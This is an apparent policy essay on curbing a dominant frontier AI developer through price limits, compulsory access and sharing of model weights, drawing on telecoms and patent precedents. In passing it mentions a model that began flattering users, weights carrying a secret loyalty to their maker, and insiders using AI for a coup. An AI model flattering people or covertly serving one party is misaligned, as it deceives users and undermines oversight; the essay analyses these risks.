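Suppose the leader sells units of model output at a price P, each unit costs c to produce, and buyers want Q units at that price. Its profit is (P − c)Q. A higher price earns more on each unit but loses some sales. Profit peaks where the two effects cancel out, which happens when Q + (P − c)Q′ = 0, where Q′ is the change in sales when the price goes up by one. Rearranging gives the markup rule:

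(P − c)/P = 1/ε

Here ε = −PQ′/Q is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales the leader loses when it raises its price by 1%. The markup is a fifth of the price if buyers can easily do without the product and ε is 5, but four-fifths if they badly need it and ε is 1.25.

In a market where Q = 100 − P and each unit costs 10, the leader's profit, (P − 10)(100 − P), is highest at a price of 55. It sells 45 units and earns 45 on each, or 2,025 in total. The elasticity at that price is 55/45, or about 1.22, so the rule gives a markup of 82% of the price, which matches the actual markup of 45 on a price of 55.

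A cap at cost would double sales to 90 and eliminate the leader's profit. Buyers would be better off by 3,037.5. Of this, 2,025 is money the leader would otherwise have kept. The other 1,012.5 comes from the 45 extra units, which are worth more to their buyers than the 10 each costs to produce.

### When chips are scarce

The example assumes that the leader can produce as much as buyers want. Suppose instead that its chips can produce only 60 units. With the price capped at 10, buyers still want 90, so 30 units of demand go unmet and someone has to decide who gets served. Buyers would want exactly 60 units at a price of 40.

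If a lottery allocates the 60 units, they are worth 2,700 more to their buyers than they cost to produce. At a price of 40 the difference is 3,600, because the units go to the buyers who value them most. But the buyers as a group prefer the lottery, because they keep the whole 2,700. At a price of 40 they keep 1,800 and the leader takes the other 1,800.

If the leader decides who gets access, it can give priority to customers who don't compete with it, and rivals then get no benefit from a low price. A regulator could avoid this by reserving some units at a low price for buyers it names in advance and letting the rest sell at the market price.

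A monopolist free to set its own price would still charge 55 and sell 45 units, leaving capacity for 15 more. A cap at 40 would bring those 15 units onto the market and cut the leader's profit only from 2,025 to 1,800. When capacity is short, a cap well above running cost can therefore achieve most of the increase in sales that any cap could. However, an AI developer would probably use the spare chips for its own research rather than leave them idle.

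### How a rival limits the price

Competition can hold the price down without any rule. Suppose the leader's output is worth 100 to a buyer, and a rival offers output worth 80 at a price of 10. The buyer gains 70 by choosing the rival, so the leader can charge at most 30, which is the rival's price plus the difference in value. If the rival's output were worth only 40, the limit would rise to 70, and with no rival it would be 100.

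The leader can charge more as its lead in capability grows, so a price limit matters most once the nearest competitor has fallen well behind. A slightly weaker model is also a poor substitute for security work when attackers have the better one, so the leader could charge a great deal for that work even if competition kept prices low for ordinary office work.

### Prices and margins in 2025 and 2026

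Prices for some of the best models fell fast in 2025. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, with its more capable successor GPT-5, which cost $1.25 when it came out in August. They date o3 to January, but OpenAI released it in April, so the eightfold drop took about four months.

Customers didn't necessarily spend less per token, because they kept moving to better models. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) report that the price users pay has stayed fairly steady in recent years while quality has improved dramatically. Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 shows that the best models could still be expensive in late 2026.

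Whether developers earned monopoly margins depends on which costs one counts. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion and the cost of running its models at perhaps $5 billion, which would make the markup about 60% of the price. But they base the cost figure on an estimate for 2024, when OpenAI had fewer users, so the true markup may have been lower.

Developers probably lose money when research costs are included. Gertz and Kilcrease cite investor documents in which Anthropic expected to become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. A new model has only a few months to earn back its cost before a better one appears and an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

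Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, had the clearest monopoly-sized margins. In its 2025 financial year it kept 75% of its $130 billion revenue as gross profit. If Nvidia followed only the markup rule, that margin would imply an elasticity of 1.33. However, few factories can make these chips, and the resulting shortage explains part of the price.

Gertz and Kilcrease expect demand for chips to exceed supply in the near term. Data centre companies had sold their capacity years ahead, and new sites were waiting for permits and electricity. A price cap set at running cost in 2026 would therefore probably have produced queues at first, with little increase in sales.

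### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A government may never need to set a price if competition will last, but may need to do so permanently if the market naturally tends towards one supplier. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two, or C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Suppose the model in the example took 1,400 of research to develop, including a normal return for investors. One company could supply 90 units for 2,300, while two companies with separate models would together spend 3,700 to supply the same amount.

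Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, expect that in many fields only one or a few large models will survive for each type of application. Training takes a lot of capital, and good data is increasingly expensive because websites that used to give it away now charge for it. The first successful model also collects data from its users, which makes it better and attracts more users. They doubt that open models will prevent this concentration, because anyone running those models at scale still depends on the dominant cloud companies. They want the government to regulate early, before AI companies entrench their economic and political power.

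In their reply, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that followers can catch up cheaply. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model released less than two years later. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made its low training cost possible, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods. They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months.

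They also think user data has lost most of its importance. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so progress depends on engineers who design good problems. Too much training on users' preferences can do harm, as when OpenAI found that one of its models had begun to flatter people. Finally, they point out that two start-ups overtook Google even though it had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017.

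The evidence so far favours Goldstein and Salib on how competitive the market has been. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before reasoning models and DeepSeek's success, and the leads of a few weeks described earlier suggest that the market is not closing to newcomers. But one of the reply's arguments is weak. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to ping-pong ball manufacturing, where once one factory reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build another as cheaply as the first company could. An AI developer that needs more capacity can add chips and run the same model on them, whereas a newcomer has to train a model first. A single model may therefore be a natural monopoly in the strict sense. Several companies can still survive because training costs little compared with the size of the market, which is the reply's stronger argument.

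The argument that followers can catch up cheaply also depends on their having time to do so. In the example of companies A and B, if training costs halve every eight months, they would fall by only 23% during A's three-month head start, while A would make two and a half years of progress. Some of followers' success may also come from distillation, which developers and the American government are trying to stop. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out another source of market power, a company's ownership of several parts of the supply chain.

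In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj consider supply chains more important than the cost of a single training run. They agree that patents and secrecy probably won't keep rivals out for long. But a rival needs computing power and the ability to serve a model to millions of people, and established companies can restrict access to both. They expect newcomers to end up building applications on other companies' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. Their preferred remedy is to split up these assets or make companies share them.

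If Goldstein and Salib are right, setting prices too early would do harm. They warn that utility-style regulation would make the government choose technical directions that even the best researchers can't predict. Without price controls, a company that improves on the best model is rewarded with high profits for a few months, until followers compete them away. This is a good reason to leave prices alone while followers are close, but it doesn't apply to a leader that has pulled far ahead. A government could therefore write the pricing rule in advance and have it take effect only when the leader's advantage is large enough to trigger the access mandate.

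### Rules for setting the price

The table applies five possible rules to the example without a chip shortage, again assuming that the model took 1,400 of research.

| Rule | Price | Units sold | Left after research | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 55 | 45 | 625 | – |
| Marginal cost | 10 | 90 | −1,400 | Lower quality |
| Cost plus a return on research | 30 | 70 | 0 | Inflated costs |
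| 40% off the list price | 33 | 67 | 141 | Higher list price |
| "Fair and reasonable" terms | Open to dispute | – | – | Delay |
| Equal treatment with the leader's own products | The leader's internal price | – | – | False accounting |

Setting the price at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, gives buyers the lowest price that still covers running the model. But it contributes nothing to the leader's research, so the leader would stop developing new models unless taxpayers or investors covered the loss. The leader would also have a reason to cut quality. If the cap is on the price per token, a model that writes twice as many tokens for the same task costs the buyer twice as much. The leader could also quietly remove safety checks and keep the savings. Gertz and Kilcrease report estimates that these checks take up 5% to 16% of the computing needed to run leading models.

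Adding a return on research fixes the funding problem, but the regulator then has to decide which research counts. The leader could include failed experiments or work on its next model. If it persuaded the regulator that the model had cost 2,025 to develop instead of 1,400, it could charge the full monopoly price of 55. A guaranteed return on everything the leader builds would also reward it for buying more chips, even though the policy is meant to limit its advantage.

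The cost of chips is hard to check when the leader designs its own. Suppose a unit costs 10, of which 6 goes to chips at the market price. At Nvidia's gross margin, making those chips costs only 1.5. A leader with its own chips could charge itself the market price and report a cost of 10 when it had spent 5.5.

A fixed discount is easy to write into law and needs no study of costs. But a leader that must sell to everyone at 40% off can set a list price of about 92 and still collect 55. The discount works only if many other customers pay the full price and would leave if it rose.

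Companies that license patents for technical standards often promise "fair and reasonable" terms. The phrase can cover products nobody foresaw when the law was written, but the buyer and the leader will disagree about what it means. The Cursor dispute lasted 96 days, and a small buyer might run out of money sooner. An arbitrator could speed this up by choosing between a price named by each side, since an extreme demand would probably lose. In the meantime, the buyer should get access at a provisional price, with any difference paid back later.

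An equal-treatment rule would require the leader to charge outsiders what it charges its own business. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, American regulators traditionally enforced such rules by requiring companies to publish their prices and charge everyone the same. Sometimes the regulator set the price itself, allowing a reasonable return on investment. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal pricing necessary for open access, because a company could otherwise shut out a customer by quoting an impossibly high price.

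A simpler starting point is the price the leader charged for its best model when it last had a close competitor. The regulator could lower this price as running costs fell, and would need a full study of costs only if the leader asked for an increase. If the leader argued that its new model is a different product that warrants a higher price, it should have to show what the new model costs to run.

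### Undercutting customers

Equal treatment is hardest to enforce when the leader competes with the companies that buy from it. Suppose it sells a unit of model output for 50 and also sells a coding tool that uses one unit per customer and has other costs of 10 per customer. An independent toolmaker with the same other costs spends 60 per customer. If the leader sells its own tool for 55, the toolmaker loses 5 on every customer it keeps by matching that price.

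The leader's true cost is only 20, so it still earns 35 on each tool. It would have earned 40 by selling the unit of output to the toolmaker, so it gives up 5 for every customer it takes. It can make this back by raising prices after the toolmaker closes. Its accounts may look fair, because its tool division has "paid" the same 50 as everyone else and recorded a loss of 5.

A regulator can test for this squeeze by asking whether the leader's tool would cover its costs if the leader had to pay the same price for access as outsiders. Here it would not, because the costs come to 60 and the tool sells for 55. But the leader could record 6 of the tool's other costs as general research, and the tool would then appear to cost 54 and pass the test. The leader could also sell the tool in a package with ten other products, so that the tool had no separate price.

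Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to ban such combinations where possible. In 1906 an American law stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so a railway could no longer favour its own freight over other people's. Officials could tell much more easily whether a railway was in a forbidden business than whether it was treating every shipper alike. To enforce equal treatment, officials often have to rely on complaints from customers who are afraid to anger their supplier.

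A government could similarly forbid the leader to sell coding tools, legal software or anything else built on its model. That would end the squeeze on toolmakers. But it would not help a rival developer whose main disadvantage is that the leader uses the model for AI research. The leader can't give up that research, because it is how the leader makes the model.

### What cheap access did in telecoms

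Telecoms regulators have faced a similar problem. Former telephone monopolies owned the copper line into almost every home, and it made little sense for competitors to lay another. European regulators therefore made the former monopolies rent their lines to competitors, a policy known as local-loop unbundling. A competitor could install its own equipment at the local exchange and sell broadband to the household directly.

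Under cost-based pricing, the rent has to cover upkeep and repay the cost of the network over its life. Suppose a line costs 1,000 to build and lasts 20 years, investors require 8% a year, and upkeep is 20 a year. Repaying the 1,000 with interest takes about 102 a year, so the annual rent is 122. If the line turns out to last 40 years, the repayment should have been 84 a year, only about 18% lower.

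The same calculation is much less certain for an AI model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and produces 100 trillion tokens a month. Recovering that cost adds $1.67 to the price of a million tokens if the model stays competitive for six months, or $0.83 if it stays competitive for a year. A regulator would have to guess at launch how long the model will stay competitive, and a rival's next release could prove the guess wrong within weeks.

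*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) found that many companies eventually used cheap access to enter the British broadband market. It compared local exchange areas that competitors had entered with areas they had not, using data on more than 5,000 areas from December 2005 to December 2009. Entry increased the number of households with broadband in the early years but not once the market had matured. It continued to improve the quality of service, measured by speed.

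The consultancy Analysys Mason was less impressed by the speeds, pointing out in *Disentangling unbundling*, a comment on a draft of the study, that the fastest competitors had also been the last to install their equipment. It also highlighted the draft's finding that rival cable networks increased broadband use, while unbundling appeared not to affect the eventual level of use. A competitor with its own network may therefore do more for customers than one that rents. For AI, this would be a reason to prefer rivals with their own models over companies that resell the leader's.

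Grajek and Röller (2012), however, found in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* that access regulation reduced telecoms investment, both by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. Their study covered more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years. Access regulation also weakened competitors' reasons to build their own networks. Grajek and Röller also describe a commitment problem, in which a regulator promises investors a good return but may not keep the promise once they have spent the money.

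Deutsche Telekom, which had to rent its lines to competitors, initiated and supported the research, as Grajek and Röller disclosed on the slides for a 2011 talk. The company had an obvious interest in the findings, though that doesn't make them wrong. Oxera's *Set free by competition* (2018) reports an estimate that European telecoms investment would have been 8.4% higher without access regulation, and that entrants would have made all of the extra investment. Oxera calls the evidence on entrants less clear-cut than the evidence on the former monopolies. It also notes that a network owner that invests less may not have enough capacity for its competitors to use. A leading AI project that invests less in chips could have the same problem.

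The timing of the price matters as well. *The Race for Telecoms Infrastructure Investment*, by Vareda and Hoernig, models two companies that can each build a network or rent from the other. The companies wait for each other to build when access is cheap, and race to build first when it is expensive. A constant price never gives the best result for society, and sometimes even a price that changes over time doesn't. The paper therefore considers "access holidays", periods in which the owner doesn't have to share its network.

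An access holiday would give an AI developer a few months of full profits on each new model before the price limit applied. That could work well while progress is gradual. But during an intelligence explosion, the leader might gain a decisive advantage in those few months, so the law would have to cancel the holiday once the lead passed the threshold.

### What a low price does about decisive advantage

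A price limit works best against a company that tries to outgrow the rest of the world. In the example, without a limit, the monopolist has 625 left after paying for its research, enough to run 62 extra units of the model for itself. A price limit of 30 leaves it with nothing and raises the buyers' total gain (what the output is worth to them minus what they pay) from 1,012.5 to 2,450.

The same effect would be enormous for a company whose AI did much of the world's work. Goldstein and Salib imagine an economy in 2045 in which each of four AI companies takes in $10 trillion a year and keeps 1%, or $100 billion, because competition is fierce. At a 50% margin, each would have $5 trillion a year to spend on chips, factories and robots. Davidson's monopolist, with an income approaching half of world output, would have far more. Holding down the margin would leave most of that money with customers,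 who could use it to build up their own industries.

But the leader doesn't have to pay for chips out of profit. AI companies were losing money in 2026 and still raised billions from investors. A permanent price limit would make investors put in less, because they would expect smaller profits later, but some might accept smaller profits in return for influence over the leader. A state-run project could use taxes instead, so a price limit would hardly affect it.

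A low price also does nothing to stop internal use, and can make it more attractive. If the leader can earn 40 by using a unit of computing in its own research, it loses 10 whenever it sells that unit for 30, so it would sell as little as the law allowed. Gertz and Kilcrease note that a developer whose model was good at picking shares might reasonably trade on the results itself rather than sell access. A price limit therefore has to come with the reserved computing capacity described earlier. Even together, the two measures offer little protection against a coup, because plotters inside the company need few chips and don't have to sell anything.

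A low price may even give the leader more chips. At a price of 55, it needs enough chips to produce 45 units for customers. At a price of 30, customers want 70 units, so it needs over 50% more chips, and its customers pay for them. A leader that decided to break the law could switch all of those chips to its own use in an afternoon. This risk would be smaller if independent cloud companies ran the model for customers, because those companies would own the extra chips.

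## Sharing model weights with rivals

Unlike an access mandate, weight-sharing would put copies of the leader's model on its rivals' own chips, where the rivals could keep using it even if the leader stopped obeying the law. But each copy would fall behind as soon as the leader improved its model.

### What a rival gets and what the leader keeps

A rival that has the model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the leader can't read the rival's queries or cut off its access. The rival can also train the model further, remove its guardrails and study its internal workings. An API customer can do these things only as far as the seller permits.

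A rival that has the leader's weights still can't build the leader's next model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes a model's weights from its training data and code. Developers who publish weights often withhold the data and code, so outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch. The leader also keeps its staff, chips and record of failed experiments. Some of its knowledge is hard to write down. One example is knowing which data to use, and in what mix, for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* describes this knowledge as "still closer to craft than process".

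A rival could still improve the model a lot through post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or researcher. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from post-training alone. If so, a good pre-trained model can support a long run of improvements. But the rival would need a lot of computing capacity and a steady supply of tasks for the model to practise on, most of which developers have to build from scratch. A speaker on Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* made a more modest claim about small companies, saying that open models with extra training could match frontier models on a specific task, though maybe not in general.

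A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how a law could define what the leader has to hand over. As Microsoft (2025) summarised it, the contract put model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models in one category. A second category, called research, included the confidential methods used to develop models and any models intended only for research or internal deployment. A weight-sharing law could require the leader to hand over everything in the first category, since weights are of little use without the code that runs them. It would also have to cover the internal models, because the leader could otherwise avoid sharing its best model by never releasing it.

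Shared weights would also carry any secret loyalty that the leader had trained into them, so a poorly designed sharing requirement could put a model that secretly serves the leader in every rival's data centre. Rivals could search the model's internals for such a loyalty, which API customers usually can't do. They may need to search the training data as well, and lawmakers could let the rivals' auditors do so on the leader's premises without giving them a copy.

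### Four forms of sharing

A government could choose between four forms, which differ mainly in who controls the copies.

| Form | Where the rival runs the model | What the rival can do with it | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to named rivals | On its own chips | Anything, including further training | No |
| Secured hardware | On locked chips at its own site | Run it, and train it within set limits | Yes, whoever holds the keys |
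| Escrow | Nowhere until release | Nothing until release | Only before release |
| Open release | On any chips it can get | Anything | No |

Giving the weights to named rivals helps their research most, because their engineers can study the model's internals and build on it. A regulator could in theory order them to delete the weights later, but could never be sure that no copy remained. Each recipient is also another place where someone could steal the weights. Someone has to choose the recipients, and a president who could remove a company from the list would have power over every company on it.

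With secured hardware, the leader delivers the weights in encrypted form, and the rival's chips check that they are running approved software before decrypting the weights, which happens only inside the chips. The rival can send in questions or training examples and get answers back, but it never has a readable copy, so it can't study the internals freely or merge the model with its own. It could still distil the model by training another one on its answers. The rival's data stays on its own premises. Companies already sell a looser version of this arrangement. Microsoft, for example, told investors in mid-2026 that it would bring models from the French developer Mistral to customers' own data centres, including ones with no outside connection. Running a model on site doesn't by itself stop customers from copying it, which depends on the security of the chips.

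Whoever holds the keys can switch the model off. If the leader holds them, its rivals are as dependent on it as API customers are, and a single ministry holding them would have the same power over every rival. A safer arrangement would divide the keys among, say, five bodies, so that switching the model off requires the agreement of any three. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) mentions a similar scheme for disabling AI hardware remotely, though its purpose there is to deter a government from seizing an AI company.

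Under escrow, the leader deposits its weights with a custodian, which releases them to named rivals if the lead passes a threshold. While the market is competitive, the leader keeps its full profits. The custodian must regularly test that the deposited model runs, and the rivals need chips ready to run it when it is released. The custodian must also be unable to run the model for its own purposes, since the policy is meant to keep access from being limited to a few organizations.

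An old deposit helps rivals much less than a recent one. In the example of companies A and B, A's lead reaches 10 index points about 17 days after A automates its research. If A made its last deposit just before automating, releasing it would cut the gap only to about 7 points. Worse, the deposit might not include the model that does A's research, so B could be unable to speed up its own. Monthly deposits are therefore too infrequent, and the leader should also have to make one whenever it starts using a much better model internally.

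When weights are released openly, nobody chooses who receives them, and no official can withdraw the model from a critic. This makes open release the best form of sharing against a leader who works with his own government. But it also gives the weights to criminals and hostile states, and licence terms do little to stop them. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese military used Meta's open models, although Meta's licence forbade it. Open weights are also of little use to anyone without many chips. A government would find open release hard to justify as long as giving the weights to several independent rivals could still prevent one project from dominating.

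### One trainer and many sellers

Davidson has suggested making weight-sharing the basis of the industry. A single body, which he calls the "Pre-Training Project", would pre-train models and check them for catastrophic risks. It could do only the post-training that these tasks require, including making AI agents to help with its research. More than five companies would fine-tune its models, build tools around them, test them for particular uses and sell them to the public.

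He hopes this would combine the advantages of one project with those of many. No other Western project could increase the effective computation used in pre-training, so Western developers would not race each other at that stage. The companies would still compete for customers, and the Project could not use its models to lobby, sway public opinion or design products that favour it.

The separation removes the Project's pricing power over the public because it has nothing to sell them. If one of the companies charges far above cost, another can offer the same underlying model for less. But the Project can still charge the companies for the model. Suppose that, in the earlier pricing example, competition forces the companies to sell at cost. If the Project charges them a royalty of 45 per unit on top of the running cost of 10, the public pays the monopoly price of 55 and the Project collects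 the full monopoly profit of 2,025.

The law therefore has to limit the royalty as well. A royalty of 20 would just cover the research cost of 1,400, and the royalty could be zero if taxpayers funded the research instead. Every company should pay the same rate, since the Project could otherwise ruin one by charging it more.

The Project would pose dangers beyond pricing, because it would have the newest model before anyone else, along with AI agents able to improve it. A few people in charge could use these to plan a coup without selling anything. Davidson proposes that outsiders monitor the Project closely, and says more work is needed to find out whether its power could be limited. The whole industry would also depend on the Project's decisions about which companies receive models and when. Sharing weights among existing rivals would at least leave several organisations that know how to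 train a model from scratch.

The boundary between the Project and the companies may also be hard to maintain. If SemiAnalysis is right about how far post-training can take a model, a limit on pre-training alone would not stop the companies from producing much of the progress themselves and starting a race in post-training. They might even automate their research with agents better than the Project's.

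### How much sharing would shrink the lead

The effect on the lead depends on how often the rival receives weights and how old they are when they arrive. Suppose the leader's best model improves by *a* index points a month, and the rival can improve whatever model it holds by *b* points a month. The rival receives new weights every *T* months, and they are *d* months old on arrival.

By the time the weights arrive, the leader has moved a·d points beyond them, so this is the smallest gap. The leader then gains a − b points on the rival each month until the next transfer, T months later. The gap is largest just before that transfer:

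largest gap = a·d + (a − b)·T

In this example, the leader improves by 1.25 points a month, the recent pace, and the rival by 1. If the rival receives two-month-old weights every six months, the gap is 2.5 points just after each transfer and grows by 1.5 points before the next, reaching at most 4 points. Without sharing, the gap would grow by 3 points a year indefinitely. The table shows the results under other conditions.

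| Situation | a | b | T (months) | d (months) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 1.25 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Rival stops improving the model itself | 1.25 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Both ten times faster | 12.5 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Both ten times faster, T and d a tenth as long | 12.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Both ten times faster, weights arrive with no delay | 12.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
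| Leader ten times faster, rival only twice as fast | 12.5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 88 |

A 40-point gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, so a schedule that works at the ordinary pace would be nearly useless in an intelligence explosion. To bring the gap back to 4 points, the leader would have to deliver weights about every 18 days, with each set no more than six days old.

Shortening the delay narrows the gap more than shortening the interval between transfers. Each month of delay adds *a* points to the gap, while each month between transfers adds only *a* − *b*, because the rival also makes progress in that time. At the ordinary pace, cutting a month from the delay narrows the gap five times as much as cutting a month from the interval. Lawmakers might make the mistake of requiring frequent transfers while allowing a long security review of each one.

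A limit measured in points, like the one suggested for the access mandate, would automatically shorten the interval as progress sped up. The delay would not shrink with it, because a court hearing or security check takes as long in an intelligence explosion as at any other time. The government would therefore have to approve the recipients' facilities in advance and hear most objections after the transfer.

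Even one transfer could make a large difference if it came at the right time. In the example of A and B, suppose one month after A automates its research, B receives weights that are half a month old. The gap falls from 15 points to 6.25, and B can automate its own research with A's model. If B then works at A's pace, the gap stays at 6.25 instead of growing to 37.5.

That last step assumes that B has the chips. Weight-sharing gives both companies equally good AI researchers, but the company with more chips can run more of them. If A can run a million copies and B 50,000, B may well fall behind again within days, as in the last row of the table. An access mandate with reserved capacity is better for a rival with few chips, because the rival can then use some of the leader's chips. The two duties work best together, because weight-sharing protects rivals with large data centres from being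 cut off and the access mandate helps everyone else.

The formula also assumes that the leader shares its best internal model and that the sharing duty changes neither company's pace. But better weights should raise b by helping the rival's research. At first, b may be lower than the rival's usual rate because its engineers have to learn to work with an unfamiliar model. They also lose some of their work on the previous one, since skills trained into one set of weights don't automatically transfer to the next.

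### Whether forced sharing would discourage investment

Developers might object that nobody will spend billions on a model that competitors will receive for free. In the pricing example, if several rivals receive the same weights at once and compete, the price falls to running cost and the leader loses all 1,400 it spent on research. Rivals may also invest less if they expect free weights. Even at the ordinary pace, the largest gap in the table rises from 4 points to 10 if the rival stops making its own improvements.

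A government could grant the leader an access holiday, a period before it has to share its weights. If the monopoly profit of 2,025 came in evenly over a competitive life of six months, the leader would recover its research cost of 1,400 in slightly more than four months. But weights that old would be about 5 points behind at the ordinary pace and about 52 at the tenfold pace. A licence fee is better because it requires no delay. The royalty of 20 per unit sold would cover the research here too, provided the leader charged itself the same rate. If the royalty applied only to sales, however, rivals could use the model in their own research for free, and that use shrinks the lead most.

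*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened when the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, was forced to share its technology. A 1956 court decree that settled an antitrust case made Bell license all its existing patents, more than 7,000 of them, without royalties. The study compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's with how often they cited similar patents of the same age and field. An earlier version, published in 2017, estimated that the decree increased citations of Bell's patents by about 17% in the first five years, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

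The increase came only from outside telecommunications. The decree left Bell in control of the telephone network and of the company that made its equipment, so a competitor with Bell's patents still had hardly anyone to sell telephone equipment to. Weight-sharing could have the same serious limitation. A leader that shares its weights but keeps most of the chips and customers might still dominate the AI market, while companies in other industries make good use of the model.

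*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied German patents that the American government confiscated during the First World War and licensed to American firms. It compared narrow fields of chemistry where firms received licences with those where they did not, using nearly 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939. American inventors went on to patent about 20% more in the licensed fields. The effect took years to build up, partly because a patent doesn't contain everything a chemist needs to know to make a dye. Weights should help a rival sooner, because the rival can run the model as soon as it has the code and the chips. Learning to build the next model may take much longer, as learning to make dyes did.

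Both results concern the companies that received the technology, whereas the objection is about the company that had to give it up. In *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) studied German patents after the same wartime seizures and found about 28% more innovation where licensing had taken place, which is evidence against the claim that owners stop trying to innovate. One possible reason for the increase is that the original inventors had to work harder to stay ahead of new competitors.

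The historical cases still provide little evidence about the effects of a permanent duty to share weights. Bell and the German firms made their inventions before they knew they would lose them, so the loss could not have discouraged that work. A leading AI project would know in advance that the government would take each new model. Bell also had a secure income from its telephone monopoly, and the decree let it charge reasonable royalties for future patents. Compulsory licensing removes only a legal barrier, because anyone can already read a patent, while sharing weights gives away a secret. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of progress.

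Bostrom, by contrast, wants investors all over the world to own shares in the leading AI companies, and governments to promise not to nationalise those companies or tax them punitively. Rivals would then have a share of the profits and some votes, which might make them less hostile. Requiring companies to share their weights for free would break the spirit of that promise, though requiring them to share for a fair fee wouldn't necessarily do so. Widespread ownership is not a substitute for sharing weights, because shareholders can't run the model and may not know what the chief executive is doing with it.

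The objection that sharing would discourage investment is therefore strong against free, permanent sharing but fairly weak against sharing for a fee once a lead becomes dangerous. Investors would know they might lose the profits of total dominance, but the policy is meant to prevent those profits, and a company could still earn a great deal from leading by a few months.

### What Microsoft may do with OpenAI's models

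The closest precedent in AI for sharing weights with a rival is voluntary. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 in return for rights that include the use of its models. For years, those rights were due to lapse once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison has traced the history of this exception. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The exception would have ended sharing at about the point where the gap between the two companies became dangerous.

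Under the contract of October 2025, Microsoft's rights to models and products instead ran until 2032 and covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. But Microsoft's rights to research, including models intended for internal deployment, were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. After that, OpenAI could have kept its strongest internal model to itself while Microsoft still had rights to the products.

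The two companies revised the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause appeared to have ended. The announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so it doesn't settle what happens to internal models. Ending exclusivity was useful for anyone worried about concentrated power, because an exclusive licence gives access to only one more company and could have prevented OpenAI from offering others the same rights.

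Microsoft paid for its rights to OpenAI's weights. In October 2025 it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI kept investing heavily while Microsoft, a much larger company, had these rights. This supports the view that requiring a company to share its weights in return for payment need not stop research. But OpenAI negotiated these terms with a partner it needed, and a forced transfer to Google or Anthropic might have had a different effect.

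The deal also provides some evidence about what recipients do. On the call about its results for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft said it was building on OpenAI's technology to cut its costs and improve its Copilot assistant. One feature now adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity of the request, which makes it faster and more accurate. On the same call, Microsoft described its own transcription and image models, which make better use of its chips. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that by June Microsoft was also building general-purpose models to compete with OpenAI. At least one recipient therefore did not rely only on the models it was given, though it had an unusual amount of money and computing capacity, and good reason to fear depending on a single supplier.

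Lawmakers should avoid copying the limits on computing power in the October terms. The limits would apply to any models that resulted if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. They were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they may not have mattered much. But a similar limit in a weight-sharing law would keep rivals from using the leader's model to catch up, which is the main reason to give it to them.

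### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the Charter's text.

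The promise in OpenAI's Charter is the reverse of weight-sharing, because a follower would help the leader. It was meant to avoid a race too hurried for safety precautions, and it might well do that. But it would also increase the lead and remove an independent rival able to inspect the leader's models and undercut its prices. OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project qualified for help, and the Charter doesn't require the assisted project to share anything in return.

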